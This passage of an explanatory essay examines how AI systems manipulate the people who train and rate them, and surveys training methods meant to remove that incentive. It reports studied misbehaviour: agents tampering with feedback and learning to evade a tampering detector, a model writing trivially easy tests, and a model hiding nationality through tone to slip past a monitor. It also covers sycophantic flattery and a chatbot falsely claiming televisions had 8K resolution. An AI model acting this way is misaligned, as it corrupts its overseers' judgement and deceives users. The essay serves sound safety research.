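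Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. This description doesn't cover all manipulation, because misdirection can involve no pressure. Most writers on pressure claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

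Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates you if he wants you to do, think or feel something and chooses his method without caring whether it shows you any reasons you have for doing so. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulative on this account, because she would switch to slogans if those worked better. Parents of small children often count as manipulative too. Klenk accepts this because he thinks manipulation is often permissible.

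The account may be too broad when applied to AI. If training selects every reply for its score, even an accurate explanation might count as careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renames carelessness "indifference" and acknowledges the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will fit every case. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. An overseer's employer can do this without first defining manipulation.

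### Four marks of manipulation by an AI system

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, considered manipulation that no designer intended. They described it by four marks:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the system's reward during training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it had reasoned or planned how the influence would serve some objective.
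- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: the influence leaves someone worse off than she would otherwise have been.

A causal diagram can show whether a system has an incentive to influence a person's state of mind. Its arrows run from the system's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward. If a path to the reward passes through the person's state of mind, the system has that incentive. For the coding assistant, one path runs from the edit to a working program to the score, and another runs from the summary to the rater's impression to the score. Whenever a person does the scoring, some path passes through that person's impression, so finding one isn't enough to distinguish manipulative systems from others.

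Covertness is a matter of degree. A rater may know that developers trained the assistant on ratings but not know which phrases earned good ones. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that any general rule can determine which kind of ignorance matters. Asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

Judging whether influence harmed someone requires a baseline. If the baseline is the person as she was before, every change looks harmful, including learning something from the news. If it is the person as she would have become without the system, someone must decide what "without the system" means and whether that person would have been better off. A mathematics tutor is useful only because it changes what students believe, so we can't avoid these questions by calling all intentional influence manipulative.

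### Why intent is hard to find in a trained model

Intent is supposed to separate systematic manipulation from accidents. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed, roughly, that a system intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its aims better. To apply this test, researchers need to know what the system expects and what it aims for. They can read both from the code of a simple planning program, but a language model has no separate record of either.

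We can't infer a model's aims from its training objective, because a model can acquire a rewarded habit without aiming at the reward. The model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence of its aims, as Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated therapy users showed.

A behavioural test suggested by Carroll, Chan and colleagues may work better: checking whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence. A developer could tell the coding assistant that only automatic tests will determine its score. If its compliments disappear, it was probably using them to win ratings, but if they continue, they may be a habit left over from training. That habit could distort the rater's scores just as much, so intent matters more for predicting how the model will behave in new situations than for deciding whether her judgement is sound.

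Even people may manipulate without consciously intending to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article considers several ways to account for manipulation by algorithms, such as dropping the requirement of intent or tracing the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it.

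Klenk judges manipulation by function instead of intention. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever any particular employee intended. On this view, a compliment that a product manager wrote into the assistant's instructions has a function, and so does one that training reinforced because it raised ratings. Cobot's habit of boring its users had no function, so it would be a mistake to blame Cobot for manipulation, even though boredom can still corrupt feedback.

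### Whose judgement counts, before or after?

An overseer's approval may not be enough to make influence on her legitimate, because the influence can change what she approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to represent this problem.

In the usual version, an action a changes the situation from s to s′, and a single reward function scores the change. The extended version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her evaluations. The system's action can now change both the situation and the person:

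(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with a probability that depends on s, θ and a

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The subscript on R means that the same event can receive different rewards depending on the person's state of mind. In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects to the first recommendation, so it scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one scores 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him produces a positive total over three or more steps. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would never want to be converted, and the converted Bob, who always would.

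Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts:

| Judgement that counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing her early can pay, if she then approves more |
| The person's at the end | The system can do anything to her that she ends up approving of |
| The person's at the start | It may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
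| What hers would have been at each moment without the system | It can't help her improve on those views, and may still influence her in ways they reward |
| Hers at each moment, but without changing how her views develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers at the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which is correct |
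| Every judgement she could come to have, compared with the system doing nothing | Inaction may be the only option that none of them opposes |

Relying on a person's first judgement can leave them worse off. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

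The researchers group TAMER with methods that use the judgement made at each moment. They group RLHF with methods that use the final judgement, because raters compare replies after reading them. TAMER fits its group only loosely, because a TAMER agent ignores later rewards.

Making other systems equally short-sighted would not solve the problem. Suppose a system loses c points once by influencing someone and then gains g points at every later step. It has a reason to do so if it plans more than c/g steps beyond the initial loss, but not if it is more short-sighted. But clickbait earns a click now and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system would use it, while a far-sighted one might not.

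The mathematics also can't distinguish corruption from learning. A rater might open every file at first, but after three months read only the summaries and think the old checks were a waste of time. She may have been swayed by confident writing, or she may have learned from the results of hundreds of edits that the summaries are reliable. The states, actions and rewards can be the same in both cases. Carroll, Foote and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose conversion could seem desirable if the same numbers came with a different story.

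However, there is often outside evidence of whether an overseer's judgment has improved. A rater who catches more bugs after being influenced than she did before has probably learned something, but if she misses more, her new confidence does not justify the influence that produced it.

### Seven cases

The table applies four of the philosophical accounts to influences on trainers and raters. It leaves out the bypassing-reason account because none of these influences bypasses reason completely, and the looser version of that account would cover nearly all of them. Some of the entries are debatable.

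| Influence | Trickery | Hidden influence | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate progress bar | No | No | No | If the designer cares only about keeping her at work |
| Progress bar with an invented head start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accurate leaderboard | No | No | Some | If the designer cares only about effort |
| Notifications about rank | No | No | Some | If the designer cares only about effort |
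| Undisclosed deliberate mistakes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Open training for raters | No | No | No | If nobody cares whether she sees why the rule makes sense |
| Undeserved praise | Yes | Unless she sees through it | No | Yes |

The accurate progress bar is objectionable only on Klenk's account, and only because of the designer's attitude. The trainer sees the same true information whatever that attitude is. A designer who would willingly have used a false bar is a bad person to leave in charge of the display, but that isn't a reason to remove the accurate one.

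Leaderboards and notifications are hard to judge because pressure comes in degrees. The Facebook trainers could ignore their rank or close the app. A paid rater whose manager sees the same ranking is less free to do so, even if the numbers are accurate and visible to everyone.

Deliberate mistakes would be a legitimate way to influence trainers if the trainers knew about them. If Knox and colleagues' trainers knew that the Tetris agent would play worse whenever they stopped responding, the agent would still be pressuring them to respond, but it would not be deceiving them. Without disclosure, a trainer who punishes a deliberate blunder judges the move correctly but gets a false idea of what the agent can do.

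Openness helps least with flattery. In Fogg and Nass's experiment, praise raised ratings even among people who knew it was automatic. "Trickery" describes this better than "hidden influence", because these people could have seen through the praise but still formed too high an opinion of their own performance.

Training raters openly seems legitimate on most accounts, but changing a question to steer their answers is less open. Even open training can go wrong if people follow the rule they were taught without agreeing with it, as some participants did in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

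The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. This helps explain why a compliment can be harmless in casual conversation but not in a review. A rater's job is to find fault with the assistant's work, and undeserved praise from the assistant makes her worse at it.

### A rule for verdicts

Many of these cases may fall under a simpler rule, which is that influence on an overseer is suspect when it makes her verdict more favorable without improving the work or her understanding of it.

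*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to peer review. It classifies influence on AI-assisted reviewing as manipulation when it shifts the outcome without a matching improvement in the scientific evidence. It also warns that if the score changes while the scientific content stays the same, the evaluator is sensitive to presentation, but the presentation may simply have become clearer. The same caution applies to overseers, so the rule has to consider the overseer's understanding as well as the work.

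Suppose the coding assistant submits 100 edits, of which 60 are sound. With plain summaries, the rater approves 48 sound edits and 12 faulty ones, so she judges 76 correctly. With summaries that link to test results, she approves 57 sound edits and 10 faulty ones, and judges 87 correctly. With confident summaries, she approves 57 sound edits and 24 faulty ones, and judges 73 correctly. Both changes raise her approval rate from 60%, to 67% with the linked summaries and 81% with the confident ones. Only the confident summaries are suspect, because she judges fewer edits correctly with them than with plain summaries.

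Measuring the accuracy of the overseer's beliefs is better than counting the facts she has learned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes. You would know more about aviation but judge its danger less accurately. Similarly, the assistant could list ten true facts about an edit and omit the one that matters.

The rule works only if we can tell whether a verdict is right, which is harder for a choice between two polite refusals than for a program that crashes. It can also flag influence that happens to help. If a harsh rater gives a fair score only because the assistant flattered her, the score is better but she understands the work no better. The flattery should still be suspect, because it would also raise the score of a faulty edit.

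More seriously, the rule covers only influence that raises verdicts. An assistant could win a comparison by making a rival's good answer look worse, so "changes" would be a better word than "raises". Leaderboards and notifications mainly affect how long people work, and the rule does not settle whether that is acceptable.

For effort, it makes more sense to ask the people concerned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform, and afterwards whether they approve of how it changed them. A company could ask trainers whether they want a leaderboard and ask again a month later. The earlier answer matters too because the leaderboard might have produced their later approval. Requiring approval both times is a rough version of the last option in Carroll, Foote and colleagues' comparison. Like that option, it would rule out some useful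 influence because people did not yet know they would value it.

### Can deception be good for the overseer?

So far, deception has counted against the legitimacy of an influence. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue that software designers should study deception more openly, because some of it benefits the user as well as the developer. They say the stigma around deception has led researchers to focus on eliminating malicious forms and ignore helpful ones.

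The journalist Kaveh Waddell applied their idea to the tax program TurboTax in an article for The Atlantic, *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars*. The program displayed an animation while it supposedly checked a customer's tax return. Waddell examined the website's code and found that the animation was the same for everyone, always took the same time, and did not appear to communicate with the company's servers once it had started. *The benevolent deception of fake progress bars* (2017) quotes another example, in which Netflix shows default recommendations when it lacks the bandwidth for personal ones.

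The defence of such designs is that the user gets the result she wanted. Someone filing a tax return wants it done correctly and doesn't need to know how many milliseconds the check took. If a short animation reassures her, she may be better off.

The designer Dieter Rams held that good design is honest. According to the University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?*, he thought dishonesty was a shortcut that lets designers win acceptance without the hard work of good design. If customers distrust a tax check because it is fast, the company could show them what it checked. That would take more effort than an animation, but it would give customers a reason for their confidence.

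The defence is weaker still for overseers, who need accurate beliefs about the system to do their job. A fake animation of the coding assistant testing its edit might reassure the rater, but reassurance is useful only if the edit is sound. Developers are also poor judges of whether such a deception is benevolent, since they benefit from good ratings. In Knox and colleagues' comparison of teachers and critics, deceiving people about their role brought no benefit, which is a practical reason for honesty.

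Planted errors are the best exception. A company can't tell reviewers which bugs it planted without making the test useless. But it can tell them in advance that some edits will contain planted bugs, and show them afterwards which ones did. That way, the reviewers consent to the practice, and the temporary deception helps them judge better.

### What developers and the law require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It treats avoiding manipulation as part of honesty, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude is supposed to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but should not exploit psychological weaknesses. The document treats reluctance to disclose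 an influence as a warning sign, much as the hidden-influence account would. It also tells Claude not to flatter people and not to deceive or manipulate its overseers.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions bar the company's models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. A separate rule against sycophancy also covers flattery with no agenda behind it.

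Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation where significant harm is likely.

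The article covers techniques that have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, which makes intent less important, but the word "purposefully" makes it matter again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which discusses a draft of the law, argues that intent need not mean humanlike planning and could refer to a systematic pattern of manipulation that leads to some outcome. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intention from the designer's aims, the purpose of the product, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. Inferring it from foreseeable effects resembles a negligence test, and it would apply to a developer who trains on users' approval knowing that flattery raises it.

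Most influence on raters would still fall outside Article 5. Persuading someone to give a faulty edit four stars instead of three rarely causes significant harm by itself. Thousands of such ratings may together cause harm later, and that harm may be hard to trace to any one of them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The Act originally applied these duties to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The duties protect people who supervise a system in use, but do little for contractors who rate its outputs during training. An ordinary coding assistant would not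 usually count as high-risk, so the duties would not cover it.

The companies' rules are broader, but they mainly describe how a model should behave, and training can reward different behavior. OpenAI warned against sycophancy in its February 2025 Model Spec, two months before it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

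## What can be done in training to prevent illegitimate influence?

A rule against flattery won't achieve much if flattering replies keep getting the best scores. Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, but this didn't solve the problem because their model learned from the ones the filter missed. Other methods try to stop influence from increasing reward, without having to recognise each instance of it. Each one blocks one route from influence to reward, and most leave at least one other open.

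### Judging an action the agent did not take

Suppose the coding assistant can choose between two actions at each step. Action A is a useful edit that merits an approval of 0.7. Action B is a weaker edit that merits 0.4, but it also triggers a cheerful message that puts the rater in a good mood, so she adds 0.4 to whatever she rates next. If she rates each action after the assistant carries it out, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.8, so training favours B.

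Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose asking her about a different action. At each step:

1. The agent draws two actions independently, using its current probabilities for each action.
2. It carries out the first.
3. The person says how much she approves of the second as a choice in the same situation.
4. The algorithm uses her answer to make the second action more or less likely.

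If the assistant carries out A and B half the time each, the rater is in a good mood for half her ratings, whichever action she is judging. Her mood therefore adds an average of 0.2 to both:

| Action | Rated when carried out | Rated on a separate draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

B still cheers her up, but this raises A's ratings as much as B's. If the assistant carries out B with probability p, both averages rise by 0.4p, so A's average is always 0.3 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that when an influence adds the same amount to any rating given at that moment, it does not change the average update.

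The method was tested in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks in the room stored each agent's feedback, so an agent could raise its score by pushing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
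| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. But a program trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge actions they never see carried out. Uesato and colleagues expect such judgments to be harder because the person has to imagine the results, as a rater would when assessing an edit that nobody has run.

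The method fails when the flattery is in the text she is judging. If B's compliment is part of its summary, it raises her rating of B but not of A. A then averages 0.7 and B averages 0.8, whichever action the assistant carries out. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that their proof does not cover them.

This is the usual situation in RLHF, where the replies that raters compare may themselves contain the flattery. Decoupled approval is more useful for an agent that acts between ratings and can change the rater's mood, what is on her screen, or the stored scores.

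### Rewarding one step at a time

The third agent in the table was short-sighted, like a TAMER agent, and maximised only the approval of its next action. It tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it did not go looking for them. Short-sightedness removes the reward for setting up an opportunity to influence someone, but not for taking one that already exists.

A short-sighted agent still needs some way to do long tasks well. In TAMER, the trainer thinks ahead and rewards moves that will pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the same division of labour to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning and their method, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, choose actions that maximise different sums:

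ordinary = reward now + expected later rewards
MONA = reward now + the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to, so a plan earns reward only if she can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, which the researchers scored on those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the Gemini model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its programs scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the Gemini model earned a lower score in training but wrote better programs, even though it received the same feedback on each step.

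In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and its decisions followed the tone. The model trained with MONA made decent decisions without using nationality.

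An assistant could similarly write honest summaries for a month so that its rater stops checking them. Ordinary training can reward this preparation if the algorithm credits the earlier summaries for later ratings. MONA does not reward it, but a rater may still come to trust an assistant too much even if training never rewarded the assistant for winning her trust.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

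The MONA paper also states that MONA cannot solve sycophancy. A flattering reply earns its reward in a single step, and the paper's analysis shows that the agent still gains by making the overseer think well of that step. If an hour of the coding assistant's work counts as one step, the assistant has an hour to build up a misleading impression. Shorter steps leave less room for this, but they require more judgements from a rater who may already be tired of approving things.

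### Removing the reward that comes through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, address the incentive more directly. They call part of a situation, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what a good outcome for it would be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their training method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action. The action gets credit for its other effects, but none for what it gains by changing the delicate part.

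In the simplest illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person to get the 10. The path-specific calculation assumes that the person is still on the short path even after a push, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, but it has no reason to push them.

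Suppose the rater gives a faulty edit 0.4 when it comes with a plain summary and 0.7 with a confident one. If the plain summary is the default and her state of mind is treated as delicate, the edit scores 0.4 with either summary. In principle, this method handles flattery inside the text being judged, which decoupled approval cannot.

In practice, the developer sees only one of the two ratings and has to estimate the other. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that experiments alone generally cannot determine these effects over several steps, so the developer also needs a causal model of the situation. The developer must also decide what counts as delicate. If this includes everything the rater believes, the assistant also earns nothing for a clear explanation that helps her recognise a sound edit. A sensible version would protect her mood and her standards but let the assistant improve her understanding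 of the edit. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that drawing this line is partly an ethical decision.

The method was tested on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so the system had an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

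The drift continued because even random recommendations changed users' tastes. The method removes the reward for changing people, but the changes can still happen as a side effect, so it is safe only if unintended influence does little harm. It also does nothing about a compliment that a product manager wrote into the assistant's instructions, since that compliment never depended on reward.

### Penalising changes in what people want

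Another option is to predict how a system would change people and penalize it for the change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose, then used it to predict how users' preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender.

The researchers chose two reference points that they considered fairly safe, rather than trying to define a bad change. One was the user's original preferences, and the other was the preferences she would have developed if she had seen random recommendations. Their training objective adds up how well the recommended items suit the user's current preferences and each of these two references. A system that changes users' tastes and then satisfies the new ones scores well on current preferences but badly on the two references.

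The table shows the results when the researchers trained and evaluated the systems with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed.

| Preferences used to score the items | Ordinary objective | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| Current ones | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original ones | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those expected under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Under the ordinary objective, users liked what they got, but they would not have liked it earlier. The penalty reduced the score on current preferences by about 30%, which a company that earns money from users' attention would notice. The other two scores rose a great deal, but the penalised system was trained to raise them, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked and can't show that users were better off.

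Real preferences are harder to observe. When the researchers trained the system on their learned model of users instead, it did nearly as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. They still had to assume a formula for how people choose items given their preferences, and they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

For overseers, such a penalty is still a proposal. A developer might predict how a rater's standards would change after three months with the assistant, and penalise the assistant if her predicted standards moved away from those of a rater who saw only plain summaries. But this would penalise the assistant even when the rater's standards changed because she had learned from experience. It would also miss a summary that misled her about one edit without changing her standards.

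### Asking after the consequences are known

A rater who scores advice immediately is partly predicting how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can make her too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show the rater what happens next before asking for a score. Waiting for real consequences can be slow or harmful, so a language model simulates them. This simulator does not need to see the conversation, so the assistant cannot improve a simulated outcome just by praising the product.

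The researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers who could not see all of a product's features. A larger language model played the shoppers and gave feedback, either right after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted, although neither did. The model trained on the later feedback told the shopper that none of the options had it.

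They then tested the finished models on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned the chatbot before deciding whether to buy. Ratings run from 1 to 5. A decision scores −1 if the participant bought a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option.

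| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models got almost the same ratings at first, although one of them left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is the best evidence from human participants for any of these training methods. However, the participants only tested the models and did not supply the training feedback. Shopping with a fixed requirement also has unusually clear outcomes.

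Hindsight works less well when an influence has no visible consequence. A buyer can discover a false claim about a television after the purchase, but nothing happens later to show that a compliment was undeserved. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, training with hindsight only reduced the original model's score from 0.685 to 0.667, while training with immediate feedback raised it to 0.700. People who did not buy anything also got no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would escape criticism. The booking model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned this kind of trick.

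Farquhar, Varma and colleagues have the more basic objection that rewarding results can also reward hidden ways of producing them, which is why MONA depends on the overseer judging an action before its results are known. They demonstrated this with the loan task by letting a fixed copy of the decision maker finish the task and using its result as the approval, instead of asking a model to rate each rewritten application. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through its tone. They recommend judging actions in advance and using other methods against flattery.

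The better approach depends on how far the developer can trust the measured outcome. If the coding assistant's edit has been running for a week, crash reports are better evidence of its quality than the rater's first impression, and the assistant can't change them by writing a confident summary, so hindsight seems better there. If the assistant also maintains the software that reports crashes, rewarding it for fewer reports gives it a reason to interfere with them.

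### Training against sycophancy itself

Flattery can earn a reward within a single reply, so some researchers target sycophancy directly. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into five parts, for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the material provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement and getting facts right. The aim is a model that ignores a user's insistence but responds to evidence. For example, the coding assistant should not change its answer because a user keeps repeating that an edit is safe, but it should reconsider if she pastes in an error message.

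The method reduced sycophancy in all five models the researchers tried. When users hinted at an answer, a kind of pressure the training had not included, sycophancy fell by up to 17 percentage points. These parts of the reward mostly concern agreement, so a model could do well on them and still praise the rater or exaggerate how thoroughly it had tested an edit.

Training can also make a model too resistant to pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the risk that a model may stop changing its mind when it should. Developers therefore need to test whether a model accepts good corrections as well as whether it rejects bad ones.

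*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) presents a way to reduce sycophancy while keeping models responsive to real evidence. Before answering, the model considers what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero on the paper's measure, which compares a model's agreement when the wording pushes it one way and then the other. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. The technique appears to work through the model's reasoning when it answers, so it would not remove a reward for flattery during training.

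*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at each major stage of their training. Most of their sycophancy was already present before training on preferences began, after they had learned from large amounts of text and from sample answers. The paper recommends choosing the data for those earlier stages with sycophancy in mind.

This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the model's starting odds. If better data had cut the starting share of flattery in the earlier example from 10% to 1%, the same training would have raised it to about 11% for susceptible users instead of 58%. Cleaning the early data would help considerably, but it would not remove the incentive, and longer training could undo the gain.

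*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes giving user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with a correction the user needs. This requires a way to tell, without relying on user satisfaction, that a correction was needed. A failing test might show this for code, but there may be no comparable check for advice about a quarrel.

A developer could also penalise signs of sycophancy inside a model. CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes a method by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman that does this with linear probes, simple formulas that detect a feature from a model's internal activity. But training against any such detector may teach the model to evade it. In Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting experiment, the tampering detector caught 98% of episodes from an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that trained against it learned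 to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can instead use a detector to decide whether to release a system. The detector then gives the agent no feedback to learn from, as long as the developer doesn't keep retraining until a system passes.

### Changing what the rater sees

The remaining route for influence is the screen on which the rater judges the work. This screen often includes a summary written by the assistant that her score will train. The following designs are proposals for preventing the assistant from influencing its score this way.

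A separate program could produce the main display, combining the list of changed files suggested earlier with the results of tests that the assistant did not write. Excluding the assistant's own tests matters because Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The rater would score the edit from this display before opening the assistant's summary, then score the summary only for accuracy. If she also recorded whether the summary changed her mind about the edit, the developer could measure how much the assistant's writing sways her.

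The developer must also avoid tuning the display to raise scores. If a company tries ten layouts and keeps the one that gets the most approvals, it may select the one that best hides faults, even though no model designed it. It is safer to plant known faults and keep the layout that helps raters find the most of them.

This arrangement would take more of the rater's time, and she would first look at the edit without a helpful explanation. The assistant would also still have some influence, because it writes the code, including comments and names that can make a weak solution look careful.

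A less demanding version borrows an idea from Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, which Uesato and colleagues discuss. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design for a question-answering system, no answer that a supervisor reads counts towards training. A developer could similarly hide the assistant's summary from raters in a random 5% of cases and train the assistant only on the scores from those cases. The summaries in the other 95% could still sway people, but training would not reward the assistant for it. The drawbacks are that most of the ratings would go unused and the assistant would have to learn to write good summaries some other way.

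Fresh raters, who have never worked with the assistant, could catch influence that builds up over time because they have not learned to trust it, grown fond of it or become used to its faults. Suppose the regular raters approve 160 of 200 edits, and fresh raters approve 130 of the same edits. The regular raters accepted 35 that the fresh raters rejected, and rejected 5 that the fresh raters accepted. The gap could mean that the assistant has made its regular raters too lenient, or that they know the project better. To find out, the developer could thoroughly test the 35 edits that only the regular raters accepted. If 28 are faulty, leniency is the more likely explanation, but if only 5 are, the regular raters were mostly right.

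These checks should stay out of the training data for the same reason the tampering detector should. They would also miss anything that sways new and regular raters equally. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the people judging the model had no history with it, but they still accepted more of its wrong answers after RLHF. Besides distance from the assistant, fresh raters need independent evidence, which they could get by running the program themselves, for example.
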